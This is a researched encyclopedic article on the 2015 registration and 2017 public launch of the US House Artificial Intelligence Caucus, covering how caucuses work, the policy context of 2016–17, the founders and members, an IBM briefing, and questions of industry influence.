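# The founding of the US Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus in 2017

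## What a House caucus can do, and how Washington saw AI in early 2017

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, or AI Caucus, is a voluntary group of members of the US House of Representatives who share an interest in artificial intelligence. John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Pete Olson, a Republican from Texas, announced it on 24 May 2017 and served as its co-chairs. Their stated aim was to inform policymakers about the technology. Delaney had registered a caucus of the same name by June 2015, but he was its only chair until 2017, and it had no public launch before then.

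A caucus of this kind can bring members and outside experts together, but it cannot pass or block a bill or compel anyone to testify. Such meetings are more useful when members have few other places to learn, as was the case in early 2017. Congress had closed its own technology office in 1995, and most of the federal government's thinking about AI came from the executive branch, where a new administration had just taken office.

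### How a House caucus works

House Democrats call their official party body a caucus, but the AI Caucus is a much looser kind of group. *Congressional Member Organizations*, a study published in January 2017 by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, counted about 800 such groups across both chambers. House groups had an average of 21 members and ranged from 1 to 294, and the average House member reported belonging to 34 groups. Most of these figures come from what congressional offices told a commercial directory, so they are approximate. Still, someone who belongs to 34 groups cannot give much time to each, so a name on a membership list is weak evidence of commitment.

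Of the 800 groups, 300 registered with the Committee on House Administration during the 114th Congress, the two-year term that began in January 2015. Registration turns an informal group into a Congressional Member Organization (CMO). According to the committee's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations* page, the organizers send a letter on official letterhead with the caucus's name, a statement of purpose, its officers and the contact details of the aides who will work on it. If the committee approves, it adds the caucus to a public list. The approval lasts only for that Congress, so a caucus that wants to keep its status has to register again after each election.

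In return, members may assign their personal staff to caucus work, mention the caucus in official communications and give it a section of their House websites. They get no new money, and a CMO has no legal identity and cannot hire anyone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2019), a later edition of the same study, a CMO also cannot have separate office space, an independent website, free official mail or stationery at public expense. Members may spend their own money on a caucus, but they may not accept funds, goods or services from private organizations to support it. As an exception, members of certain large caucuses have been able to pool staff and part of their office allowances since 2015. Only four groups had that status in the 115th Congress, which began in January 2017.

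In practice, aides in the chairs' offices do the work alongside their regular duties. Many caucuses invite outside speakers, which is an inexpensive way for a group without researchers to learn about a subject.

Unlike a caucus, a standing committee has its own budget and professional staff, and the House refers bills to it by subject. Its members can hold official hearings, summon witnesses, amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. A caucus can hold briefings, and its members can draft a bill together, but they introduce it as individuals and it goes to the committees like any other bill.

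Many observers consider the Democratic Study Group, which moderate and liberal House Democrats founded in 1959, the first modern caucus, but according to the Congressional Research Service, such groups began to multiply only in the 1970s. Until then, scholars of Congress argue, junior members were expected to defer to committee chairs, wait for seniority and develop a narrow specialty. As elections came to depend more on the individual candidate and less on the party, members wanted to show voters that they were working on an issue, and to work on it without a chair's permission. A caucus let them do both. Members can found one without legislation or a change to House rules, and they can join as many as they like. A caucus can draw attention to a neglected subject, improve a member's standing with particular constituents, and give members from both parties a place to settle differences.

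A caucus can also take up a subject over which committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented. This especially suits AI, because self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, autonomous weapons and job losses fell to different committees, and no House committee was responsible for AI as a whole.

Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service have long argued that caucuses are so numerous that each one means little, that they compete with committees and fragment policymaking, and that they can win special interests more attention than they deserve. The television presenter Lou Dobbs asked in 2007 whether Congress really needed a Swaziland caucus. The objection about special interests is the most serious for a technology caucus, because members who have no researchers of their own will probably turn to people who work in the field, many of whom have a commercial stake in what Congress does.

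### What Congress gave up in 1995

Before 1995, members could pool public money to fund caucuses, and the best-funded ones did serious research. The Democratic Study Group had 18 full-time employees and a budget of $1.6 million in 1993, and even Republicans subscribed to its reports on pending bills. Some of the funded caucuses also kept bad accounts, and Pat Roberts, a Republican from Kansas, told a House hearing that $7.7 million had gone missing. When Republicans took control of the House in January 1995, they abolished all 28 funded caucuses on the first day, and 96 staff members lost their jobs. David Obey, a Democrat who had once chaired the Study Group, objected that "centralizing information is a very dangerous thing."

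Later the same year Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972. The office was meant to give Congress technical expertise equal to that of the executive branch, according to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, a 1995 New York Times report. It employed about 140 specialists on $22 million a year, according to a 2006 column at Common Dreams. Its studies were done at the request of congressional committees. It produced nearly 800 reports, on subjects that included telecommunications and computers, according to Coates in *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* In *In Memoriam*, a 1995 tribute in the Congressional Record, Houghton gave the closing date as 29 September 1995 and praised the office's "objective, thorough analysis."

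Critics objected to the office partly because of its cost and partly because they doubted its usefulness. They said it duplicated research available elsewhere, and its director conceded that reports sometimes arrived after the legislation they were meant to inform. According to the journalist Chris Mooney, quoted in io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*, Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, favored a "free market" approach in which members would call scientists and inform themselves. Bob Palmer, a former Democratic staff director of the House science committee, thought this "completely bizarre" and asked who would choose the scientists.

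Palmer's question applies to any caucus that learns from invited guests. The content of a briefing depends on who invites the guests and who is available that week. A standing agency can commission a study, compare conflicting expert views and keep what it has learned when members leave office.

The Congressional Research Service continued to advise Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began a small technology-assessment pilot in 2002, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry on the old office. The pilot did not become a full team until 2019. In the meantime, Congress had no specific institution for advice on science and technology, according to *Science and Congress* in The New Atlantis.

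### The executive branch studies AI, 2016

The imbalance that the office had been meant to correct was easy to see in 2016. In May, the Obama White House set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the Social Security Administration. The White House also held five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for comments. On 12 October, the National Science and Technology Council published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with 23 recommendations.

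Much of it concerned AI already in use or close to it. The council noted that the best error rate on a well-known image-recognition test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. It was cautious about regulation. When AI is added to a product the government already regulates, such as a car or an aircraft, the council said officials should first ask whether existing rules cover the risk, and then whether those rules need adapting. They should also look for ways to reduce the burden on innovation without giving up safety. The council also raised fairness in automated decisions about people, the difficulty of explaining how a trained system reaches its answers, and the legal and ethical questions of moving weapons away from direct human control.

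The council gave less weight to machines that might match or surpass people across the full range of tasks. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that such "General AI" was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy." It also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not those fears were justified. In either case, it favored working on today's security, privacy and safety problems and funding research on the longer-term ones. Someone who expected General AI much sooner could reasonably have disputed that the same policies suited both cases.

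On 20 December, a month before leaving office, the administration released a separate report on jobs, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Its economists cited estimates that automation threatened anywhere from 9 to 47 percent of jobs over the next decade or two, a range so wide that it suggests little was known. For comparison, they noted that shrinking and closing businesses already destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and that new jobs slightly outnumber the ones lost. The economy could therefore perhaps absorb even a large shock, depending on how fast it came and how concentrated the losses were in particular occupations.

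The economists were more confident about who would be hurt. Research consistently found that the threatened jobs belonged to lower-paid, less-educated workers. Past layoffs suggested the damage would last, since displaced workers still earned at least 10 percent less than their old wages ten or more years later. The economists proposed investing in AI, educating people for the jobs it would create, and strengthening unemployment insurance and other support for those it displaced. The White House's web summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), named drivers and cashiers as occupations likely to face displacement or restructuring. The full report ended by leaving the problem to "the next Administration and its successors" and listed Congress among those who should keep discussing it.

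### The Senate holds a hearing

Between the two reports, on 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence." Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, called it the first congressional hearing on AI. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Ted Cruz, 2016) makes the slightly narrower claim that it was the first "focused solely" on the subject, and The Register (2016) described it more narrowly still, as the first in the Senate. Cruz himself said the field was 60 years old, so Congress was starting late by any of these accounts.

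Cruz told the room that Congress had a duty to "begin to learn about the vast implications" of the technology. To explain why, he cited a forecast from the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035, and he warned that ceding leadership to China, Russia or other governments would have consequences for national security. Competition with China was therefore part of the congressional case for studying AI six months before the House caucus launched.

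The five witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and a Texas cancer center. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, OpenAI's chief technology officer called the hearing "an important first opportunity" for senators to understand AI's potential impacts. Asked about machines with general intelligence, Brockman estimated that they were 10 to 100 years away. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) reports that the senators seemed most interested in removing barriers to innovation, and observed that technology moves much faster than policy. But Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, raised the problem of job losses. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked, according to Inverse.

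### A new administration and an argument about robots

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2017. Nextgov's *Trump’s Treasury Secretary Says One of the Top Threats to US Jobs* (2017) pointed out that he had blamed globalization for lost American jobs, while economists largely blamed automation. On 24 March, at an event described in Axios' *Mnuchin* (2017), the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said of AI taking human jobs that "it's not even on our radar screen" and put it 50 to 100 years off. He was optimistic and not worried at all about robots displacing people in the near future. He thought robots in our lifetime would do mundane things such as folding towels.

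Mnuchin spoke just after the accounting firm PwC had estimated that 38 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation by 2030. Days later, a National Bureau of Economic Research study found that each additional robot had eliminated 6.2 jobs between 1990 and 2007. Fortune (2017) reported both figures along with the outrage at Mnuchin, whose critics included Lawrence Summers, a Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton. PwC was forecasting how many jobs would be exposed to automation, while the other study estimated the effect robots had already had, over a period that ended before the advances in machine learning that prompted the White House reports. Public debate tended to conflate the two, and "AI" in the politics of 2017 often meant automation of any kind.

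The same debate produced a proposal to tax robots. In February 2017, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot that takes over a person's work much as the person was taxed, both to slow automation and to pay for retraining and for jobs in care and teaching. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax the same month. Summers opposed Gates's version in March, arguing that robots create wealth and are hard to distinguish from other labor-saving technology. In April, the World Economic Forum published an article with a compromise position in its title, *The robots shouldn't be stopped, but we need to keep things fair* (2017).

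Mnuchin retreated from his remark two months later, on 24 May, at the House Ways and Means Committee's *Hearing on the President's Fiscal Year 2018 Budget Proposals* (2017). Delaney and Olson announced the AI Caucus the same day. Axios reported that Mnuchin said that by artificial intelligence he had meant something like R2D2, the robot in Star Wars. He accepted that self-driving cars were coming soon and that workers needed to prepare. Taken at face value, his explanation is fairly close to the view of the Obama White House, which had also put General AI decades away. It fits his original answer less well, since the question in March had been about jobs.

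He had come to defend the budget that the administration had released the day before. It proposed $6.7 billion for the National Science Foundation, a major funder of academic AI research. That was a cut of about 11 percent, according to figures given at a House Appropriations Committee (2017) hearing in June.

Two better-known causes for alarm about AI, Elon Musk's warning to the nation's governors and China's national AI plan, came in July 2017, too late to have prompted the caucus.

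## How the caucus was formed: the 2015 registration and the 2017 launch

Delaney first registered the AI Caucus during the 114th Congress (2015–2017), and the House's lists of registered caucuses show roughly when. News reports usually date the caucus to May 2017.

### The 2015 registration

The Committee on House Administration updates its list of registered caucuses from time to time during each Congress. Its *113th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (updated 10 October 2014) has no AI caucus where one would appear alphabetically. The next Congress's list, *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (updated 30 June 2015), includes a "Congressional Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus" with Delaney as its only chair.

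Every registration lapses when a Congress ends, so Delaney must have filed this one after the new Congress convened on 6 January 2015. The 2014 list gave the date the committee approved each caucus, but the 2015 list did not, so the lists can only place the registration within a window of just under six months.

Delaney therefore registered his caucus at least ten months before the Obama White House set up its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, and at least seventeen months before the Senate hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence." Neither can have prompted him to register it, although both may have made it easier to find colleagues in 2017. His reason for registering it is unclear.

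The committee's 2016 edition, updated on 18 July, still lists Delaney as the only chair. The lists cover officers only, and each caucus keeps its own roll of members, so a few colleagues could have joined without appearing there. A single chair was not unusual. The Article I Caucus, listed just above Delaney's, also had only one, the Colorado Republican Ken Buck. But a closely related group on the 2015 list, the Caucus on the Internet of Things, already had a chair from each party, the Democrat Suzan DelBene and the Republican Darrell Issa. It is unknown whether Delaney looked for a Republican co-chair.

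No briefing, press release, membership list or news report from the caucus's first two years has come to light. It may have met privately, but the simplest explanation is that Delaney registered the name, which committed him to nothing, and did little with it. The caucus was also easy to overlook among so many. The 114th Congress had more than twice the 350 caucuses and informal groups that the Congressional Research Service had counted in the Congress of 2003–04.

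### Registering again in 2017

The AI Caucus is absent from the first available list for the new Congress, *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2017), which the committee updated on 3 February 2017. This is weak evidence that Delaney had dropped the project, because the new Congress was only a month old and many groups had yet to file their letters. The Baseball Caucus, the Academic Medicine Caucus and the American Sikh Congressional Caucus were all on the 2016 list and are also missing from the February one.

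All three were back by 28 September, the date of the committee's next available edition, as was the AI Caucus, now with Delaney and Olson as its officers. The committee must have approved the new registration during those eight months. The founders announced the caucus publicly in May, which makes approval in the first half of that period more likely but doesn't prove it, since members can announce a caucus before the committee approves it.

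### The announcement of 24 May 2017

Delaney's office announced the new arrangement in a press release, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, dated 24 May 2017 on the caucus's home page. The office introduced Olson as co-chair, named five other members, and said the caucus aimed to inform policymakers about AI. It said the caucus had "already begun meeting with experts this Congress", but did not identify them. It added that the caucus would take part in a briefing hosted by IBM on 28 June.

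The last paragraph contains the sentence "Congressman Delaney first founded the AI Caucus in 2015." It comes between the list of members and a note that Fortune magazine had named Delaney one of the world's 50 greatest leaders. Olson's office released its own version, *Olson Helps Launch Artificial Intelligence Caucus*. The text is nearly identical and names the same five members, but it puts Olson's quotation first and doesn't mention 2015.

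Most reporters treated 2017 as the start of the caucus. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) reported that Delaney and Olson founded it in May. The Hill's *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy* called it new and named the two men as its co-founders. NPR's *Lawmakers* (2017), an interview with both chairs that October, also gave May as the founding date, as did The Washington Times (2018). These accounts all followed the same announcement, so they do not independently confirm a 2017 founding. A reporter who had only Olson's version would have had no reason to look for an earlier date.

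Delaney's office had an obvious interest in claiming an early start, so its word alone would be fairly weak evidence that the caucus existed in 2015. The committee's 2015 list settles the question, because the committee compiled it for routine purposes two years before the launch, when nobody had a reason to dispute who came first.

The press accounts are still useful. The body that Delaney and Olson launched "for the 115th Congress" was formally new, with its own registration. It also had a Republican co-chair, publicly named members and a scheduled event, none of which is on record for 2015 or 2016. Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney* called Delaney "founder and co-chair," which fits both the 2015 registration and the 2017 launch. In *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*, a tribute from the end of the 115th Congress, Olson spoke of working with Delaney over "the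 past two years," which is also consistent with both.

Adding a Republican co-chair was probably the most important of the 2017 changes. Republicans held the House majority from 2011 until January 2019, and the majority party chooses every committee chair and decides which bills reach the floor. A caucus led only by a Democrat could still have invited speakers, but it would have had more trouble persuading Republicans to attend, and any bill it wanted to pass would eventually have needed a Republican sponsor.

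### The two founders

Before entering Congress, Delaney founded or co-founded two publicly traded lending companies, HealthCare Financial Partners, which lent to small health-care providers, and CapitalSource, which lent to small and mid-sized businesses. He won his seat in 2012, in a district that ran from the Washington suburbs to the mountains of western Maryland. His committee posts in the 115th Congress gave him little formal say over AI. He sat on the Financial Services Committee and on the Joint Economic Committee, which studies the economy but cannot approve legislation.

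His background suggests that he was more interested in what AI would do to businesses and jobs than in the technology itself. In July 2017, two months after the launch, he announced that he would run for president in 2020. A caucus on a fashionable subject could help a little-known congressman look farsighted, but he had registered it in 2015, when AI was less fashionable and few people were likely to notice.

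Olson had a more technical background, with a computer science degree from Rice University. He had flown patrol aircraft for the Navy and worked for two Texas senators before winning his seat in 2008. His district covered suburbs south and southwest of Houston and included NASA's Johnson Space Center until new boundaries took effect in 2013. In his first term he was the senior Republican on the House science committee's space subcommittee.

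Olson was a useful partner because by 2017 he sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, where he was vice chairman of the energy subcommittee. The full committee handles telecommunications, consumer protection and much of health policy, and that year it wrote a bill on self-driving cars, which the House passed in September. According to the Committee on House Administration's 2014 list, Olson had also co-chaired the Congressional Aerospace Caucus with Donna Edwards, like Delaney a Maryland Democrat.

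How the two men came to work together is not on record. Neither office explained in its announcement who had approached whom.

### The first members

The other five members were all Democrats. The table shows their main committees in the 115th Congress and the other technology or business caucuses they led according to the House lists.

| Member | District | Committees | Related caucuses |
|---|---|---|---|
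| Jared Polis | Colorado's 2nd, including Boulder | Education and the Workforce; Rules | Innovation and Entrepreneurship (114th Congress) |
| Derek Kilmer | Washington's 6th, including most of Tacoma | Appropriations | Aerospace |
| Anna Eshoo | California's 18th, in Silicon Valley | Energy and Commerce | Medical Technology |
| André Carson | Indiana's 7th, in Indianapolis | Intelligence; Transportation and Infrastructure | None found |
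| Debbie Dingell | Michigan's 12th, including Dearborn and Ann Arbor | Energy and Commerce | Smart Transportation; 5G |

Though the caucus was small, its members worked on many of the policy areas that AI affected. Eshoo, Dingell and Olson sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Eshoo had until recently been the senior Democrat on its communications and technology subcommittee, and Dingell represented the city where Ford has its headquarters. Kilmer sat on the Appropriations subcommittee that funds the National Science Foundation. The day before the launch, the Trump administration had proposed cutting the foundation's budget. Polis, who had made a fortune from internet businesses, sat on the education committee, where he could raise job training. Carson sat on the intelligence and transportation committees.

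None of the seven sat on the Science, Space and Technology Committee, which oversees much federal research, or on Armed Services, although the Obama White House had raised questions about autonomous weapons. The members could still discuss these subjects, but they had no one on those committees to bring their ideas into a hearing or a bill.

It is harder to judge how much time the members gave the caucus. In February 2017, Polis, Kilmer, Eshoo and Dingell already co-chaired at least 16 other caucuses between them, according to the Committee on House Administration, including ones on dietary supplements, emergency calls, Finland and the Netherlands. Dingell, at least, was still taking part in December 2018, when Axios (2018) interviewed her alongside Delaney and Olson at an event on the impact of AI.

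The Washington Times gave a slightly different account, reporting that all five joined "shortly after" Delaney and Olson founded the group. The launch announcements from both offices are better evidence because they were issued on the day, and they name the five, who were therefore members by 24 May at the latest. Some may have joined earlier, perhaps even during the caucus's quiet first two years, but no record shows this.

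Including its founders, the caucus had seven known members at its launch, about a third of the average for House groups. Six were Democrats, and Olson was the only Republican. The founders could fairly call the caucus bipartisan because each party supplied a chair, but its membership was lopsided for a House with a Republican majority.

No available source from 2017 or 2018 identifies a second Republican member, though others may well have joined later in the 115th Congress as interest in AI grew. The committee's 2018 edition of the list, updated on 11 December, still has Delaney and Olson as the only officers and does not cover ordinary members. Olson's tribute to Delaney mentions no other members.

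## What the founders wanted Congress to learn, and who did the teaching

Delaney and Olson gave the caucus two goals. The launch release from Delaney's office said it would inform policymakers of the "technological, economic and social impacts" of advances in AI, and would work to ensure that rapid innovation "benefits Americans as fully as possible." The second goal is based on the assumption that there will be benefits. Neither goal covers national security, although Cruz had raised it at the Senate hearing six months earlier.

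Security first comes up in October 2017, when NPR interviewed both men. In the highlights published by the Boston broadcaster GBH (2017), Olson listed safety, cybersecurity, information security and data security among the issues AI raised. Delaney imagined AI-equipped drones that could kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds, and he wanted the Defense Department to report to Congress on how AI would affect its weapons. By 2018 he was warning Bloomberg Law that other countries hoped to leapfrog America's conventional military strength with cyberattacks and AI. In June 2026 the Congressional AI Caucus still had the same mission statement on its website, with no mention of security.

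### Education before legislation

In a July 2017 opinion article in The Hill, *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*, Delaney wrote that Congress was "largely uninformed" about what AI would look like and do. He argued that lawmakers who act without facts risk responses that are "at best irrelevant or at worst extreme," so the first step was to educate Washington. According to his office, Pete Olson later gave the caucus motto as "Educate then Legislate."

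The claim that Congress knew little is easy to accept, because it had closed its own technology office. Delaney offered less support for the claim about bad laws. He gave no example of an irrelevant or extreme law, but asked readers to imagine that earlier generations had held back the telephone, the radio or the personal computer. He worried that Congress would regulate too much too soon, and also that it would do too little too late for workers. Both worries are reasonable, but the motto suits only the first, because waiting to legislate also delays help for people who lose their jobs.

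Delaney told reporters in June that he wanted to give colleagues a "balanced perspective," but he and Olson were already optimistic about AI. In the launch release, Delaney wrote that AI had tremendous potential to be a "positive transformational force," though he acknowledged "understandable concern" about existing jobs. Olson went further, saying AI would be such a force. Nextgov described the caucus's mission as primarily to show lawmakers that the technology "isn't evil." The message had changed little by December 2018, when, at an event covered in Axios' *The Reality of the Artificial* (2018), Delaney and Olson urged Americans to embrace AI rather than fear it.

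People with a firm opinion can still organize a fair briefing. Delaney also thought his colleagues began with an exaggerated fear of AI. He said that when they heard about it, they thought of the Terminator films and the "singularity," the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence grows beyond human control. If he was right, some reassurance would have given them a more balanced view.

The evidence is mixed on how alarmed Congress was about AI. The senators at the 2016 hearing seemed most interested in removing barriers to innovation, which does not suggest panic. But GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, from the following Congress, gives fear of job losses as one reason the caucus's meetings were well attended. Jerry McNerney, the California Democrat who succeeded Delaney as co-chair, said the meetings drew about 15 members on average, with staff packed "shoulder to shoulder,"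 while most other caucuses' meetings drew few people. No comparable figures exist for 2017.

### The IBM briefing of 28 June 2017

Nextgov called the event IBM hosted on 28 June the caucus's inaugural briefing, but the caucus had recently met Amazon and Google, according to Gizmodo's *IBM Is Clueless About AI Risks*.

David Kenny, the senior vice president in charge of IBM's Watson AI system, made the company's case in an open letter to Congress, which Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson SVP to Congress* dates to 27 June. According to Futurism's *IBM is Challenging Congress's Apocalyptic Perceptions of AI*, he argued that earlier inventions such as the bar code scanner and the cash machine had made work more efficient and created jobs. He warned that the United States would lose its competitive advantage if it taxed AI or otherwise held it back. He also wanted AI companies to be open about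 how their systems reach decisions.

Kenny scorned people who disagreed, writing of "fearful prophets" who foresaw massive job losses or an AI "overlord." He said the "real disaster" would be to abandon or inhibit the technology before it reached its potential. People were already being harmed every day, he argued, by not knowing things such as what was wrong with a patient. He dismissed both a robot tax and a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, as "short term cop-outs." He thought the country's problem was a shortage of workers who could work alongside AI. Many of the jobs required technical training but not always a bachelor's degree, so he wanted schools to emphasize skills over degrees.

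The next day, Delaney spoke to reporters alongside Kenny and Dean Garfield, the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represented companies including Google, Facebook and Apple. All three dismissed the idea that AI would cause widespread job losses, according to The Hill. Delaney said the notion that there would be no jobs was "not well founded," and Kenny expected AI to create "a lot more good than disruption." Garfield said his association would be happy to help educate Congress. No transcript or attendance list for the briefing itself has been found.

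Delaney agreed with Kenny about the overall effect of AI but was more worried about the people it would hurt. He compared AI to globalization, which he considered a net gain but not "positive for everyone." He said the government should have known who would lose from globalization and could have done more for them. He called this a "failure of public policy" and did not want it repeated.

He did not rule out the robot tax either. He said that anyone who expected a lot of disruption and wanted the government to manage it would need to find the money somewhere. He thought wage support was more realistic in the short term, meaning public money to raise pay in jobs that society needs but that have no good economic model. He added that it was too early to discuss specific solutions. His July article proposed making it easier to start a business, spending more on research and infrastructure, making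 benefits portable between jobs, and checking that the safety net could cope. As a Democrat and former chief executive, he might well have favored most of these measures even without AI.

In October he told NPR that innovation had "always created more jobs than it's taken away." That may be true of the economy as a whole, but the Obama White House's economists had found that displaced workers still earned less a decade later. Delaney's comparison with globalization addressed this problem, while Kenny's examples of the bar code scanner and the cash machine did not.

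Delaney and Kenny also agreed that companies should be able to explain what their algorithms do. "It cannot be a blackbox," Kenny said, adding that IBM had built Watson so that people could always see how it reached an inference and check it for bias. This was a strong claim, because the White House had described explaining trained systems' answers as a difficult problem. Explaining one decision also may not reveal a bias that is visible only across thousands of them. Delaney said that if the industry didn't provide enough transparency, Congress would need to consider legislation, which was the closest he came that day to threatening a rule. Neither man said how much explanation would be enough or who would judge it.

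Gizmodo called Kenny's remarks "as self-serving as they were reckless" and asked three people in the field about the letter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought IBM feared government limits and taxes because it had staked the company on AI. He objected to treating any mention of risk as an attack on progress. He said that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are trying to prevent them, and that the Chernobyl disaster had done the nuclear industry far more harm than warnings about meltdowns could. On jobs, he pointed out that the "fearful prophets" included Nobel laureates in economics, and that Kenny had not answered their arguments.

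Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, said the letter read "like a corporate press release." Kenny had written that critical decisions would always require human judgment. Tallinn replied that this would be true only if researchers did the hard work of making increasingly autonomous systems stop and hand control back.

Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, agreed with IBM. She said uninformed people were raising unfounded fears that could lead to restrictive rules and stifle responsible innovation. Gizmodo did not mention that Rossi also worked for IBM at the time. There is no record that Russell or Tallinn ever addressed the caucus.

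### Musk's warning and driverless cars

In July, Elon Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization." Delaney disagreed in his article, but he praised Musk as someone who understood technology deeply and called the warning a challenge to lawmakers to start studying AI. He wrote that AI was "less about the Terminator" and more about finding cancer treatments, improving crop yields and making oil rigs safer.

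Olson was blunter in the NPR interview. He said Musk was playing on people's fear of change and that an AI takeover "won't happen," because the machines learned over time from their activities. That describes how the systems worked in 2017, but it doesn't show that more capable ones would stay under control. Delaney argued more carefully that there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" between the technology of the day and a catastrophe, through programming, transparency and rules that business and government wrote together. Those opportunities only help if people recognize and take them, which is close to Tallinn's point about Kenny's letter. The need to act on them also gives Congress a reason to pay attention early, even if most members consider Musk's scenario remote.

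Olson was the more enthusiastic of the two about driverless cars. He told NPR that they would greatly reduce fatal accidents and give elderly and disabled people their mobility back. When asked who would be liable for a crash, he said that education would solve the problem and that lawsuits would settle the occasional mistake. He did not say whether the owner, the manufacturer or the software company should pay.

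He sounded less sure a month later. In PJ Media's *Congressman* (18 November 2017), he said that learning machines with access to all sorts of information were "pretty scary" and that "we've got to get control of it." He still expected driverless cars to be much safer, but he thought people would find it hard to let go of the wheel, and he didn't want to rush. His pickup truck reported low tire pressure to his dealer, and he reasoned that if information could get out of a car, hackers could get in and perhaps take over the steering. He wanted Congress to stay out of the market's way while making sure that companies protected safety, privacy and individual rights, but he did not explain how it could do both.

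### The other teachers

Olson made those remarks after a congressional briefing called "Machines that Learn: Can They Also Be Taught Human Values?" One panelist, David Danks, the head of Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department, told PJ Media that Uber led in self-driving software because it had more data. He also complained that technology companies were making the important decisions about personal data while regulators and judges improvised. He said Europe had taken a hard line on data protection, while the United States had "sort of abdicated." It is unclear whether the AI Caucus organized the briefing, but Olson, its Republican co-chair, heard at least one speaker who wanted better-informed regulation and an open public debate.

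The caucus had a clearer connection to an online discussion on 3 October 2017, which it lists among its videos as a Facebook Live conversation with Suchi Saria, a computer science professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Sebastian Thrun. Thrun had been a professor at Stanford and had founded Google's X laboratory, so he could speak for either academia or industry. Delaney wrote in July that specialists and policymakers from Europe and the United States had briefed the caucus that year, but he did not name them. He also mentioned IBM events "this month", which could mean a second round in July or just the June briefing.

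The outside guests of 2018 are easier to identify, though mostly from events run by other organizations. The caucus's Twitter feed shows both co-chairs at a Politico discussion on the future of work with Osonde Osoba, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, and Byron Auguste, who ran a nonprofit that helps people without degrees find better jobs. Delaney spoke at another Politico event, to which the chipmaker Intel had invited speakers. Garfield was on the program again, as was Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who studied the social effects of AI. Olson opened a panel on AI in health care hosted by ACT, a trade association for app developers.

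### Did industry teach its own regulators?

Amazon, Google and IBM, which sold AI, are known to have met the caucus by the end of June 2017, as is the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbied for companies that sold it. No labor union, consumer group or civil rights organization appears among the known speakers that year, although jobs and bias were two of the main subjects. The caucus's mission statement had also left these groups out, promising experts from "academia, government and the private sector."

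The companies building AI systems knew things that Congress needed to learn. But Kenny used the occasion to argue against a tax that would have cost IBM's customers money, and there is no record of anyone speaking for the tax there. Russell told Gizmodo that IBM had every right to petition Congress, but he also pointed to the size of its lobbying and public relations budget.

Cheryl Chumley made a harsher accusation in a Washington Times opinion column on 8 March 2018. She argued that caucus members were well placed to "push policy that fills their own pockets," and supported this with campaign donation figures from the website OpenSecrets. The column gives no figures for Olson, Eshoo or Carson. Its main figures for the other House members are below.

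| Member | Donor named in the column | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney | JPMorgan Chase | $70,600 | 2011–2018 |
| Polis | Foundry Group, a venture capital firm | $73,250 | 2007–2018 |
| Polis | Alphabet, Google's parent company | $2,700 | 2017–2018 |
| Kilmer | Microsoft | $19,200 | 2017–2018 |
| Kilmer | Boeing | $10,500 | 2017–2018 |
| Dingell | Boeing | $15,200 | 2017–2018 |

Other records suggest the amounts are plausible but show less than Chumley claimed. Federal law bars companies from donating to candidates directly. OpenSecrets normally combines gifts from a company's employees with those from its political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects voluntary donations and passes them to candidates. The federal data in ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from to Friends Of John Delaney* show nine gifts from JPMorgan's PAC totaling $25,500, so individuals probably gave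 most of the rest. Only one of the nine, for $2,500, came after the caucus launched. Delaney's seat on the Financial Services Committee is a more obvious reason for a bank to support him than its interest in AI. His largest sources of money were people at two companies he had run, CapitalSource and Alliance Partners, who gave $140,900 and $56,975, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Kilmer's records are similar. Legilist's *Individual Contributions* puts donations from Microsoft employees at $18,200 for the 2018 election cycle. Microsoft's PAC gave him $37,500 in 18 gifts between 2012 and 2022, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from to People For Derek Kilmer*. Those gifts began before the caucus existed, and Microsoft is one of the largest employers in his state. The $2,700 from Alphabet was the most one person could give a candidate per election that cycle.

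Campaign money is also not personal income, so these records cannot show that anyone personally profited. They do show that companies with an interest in technology policy had long supported several members, but that would be true of many members of Congress. The choice of speakers is better evidence of industry influence than the donations.

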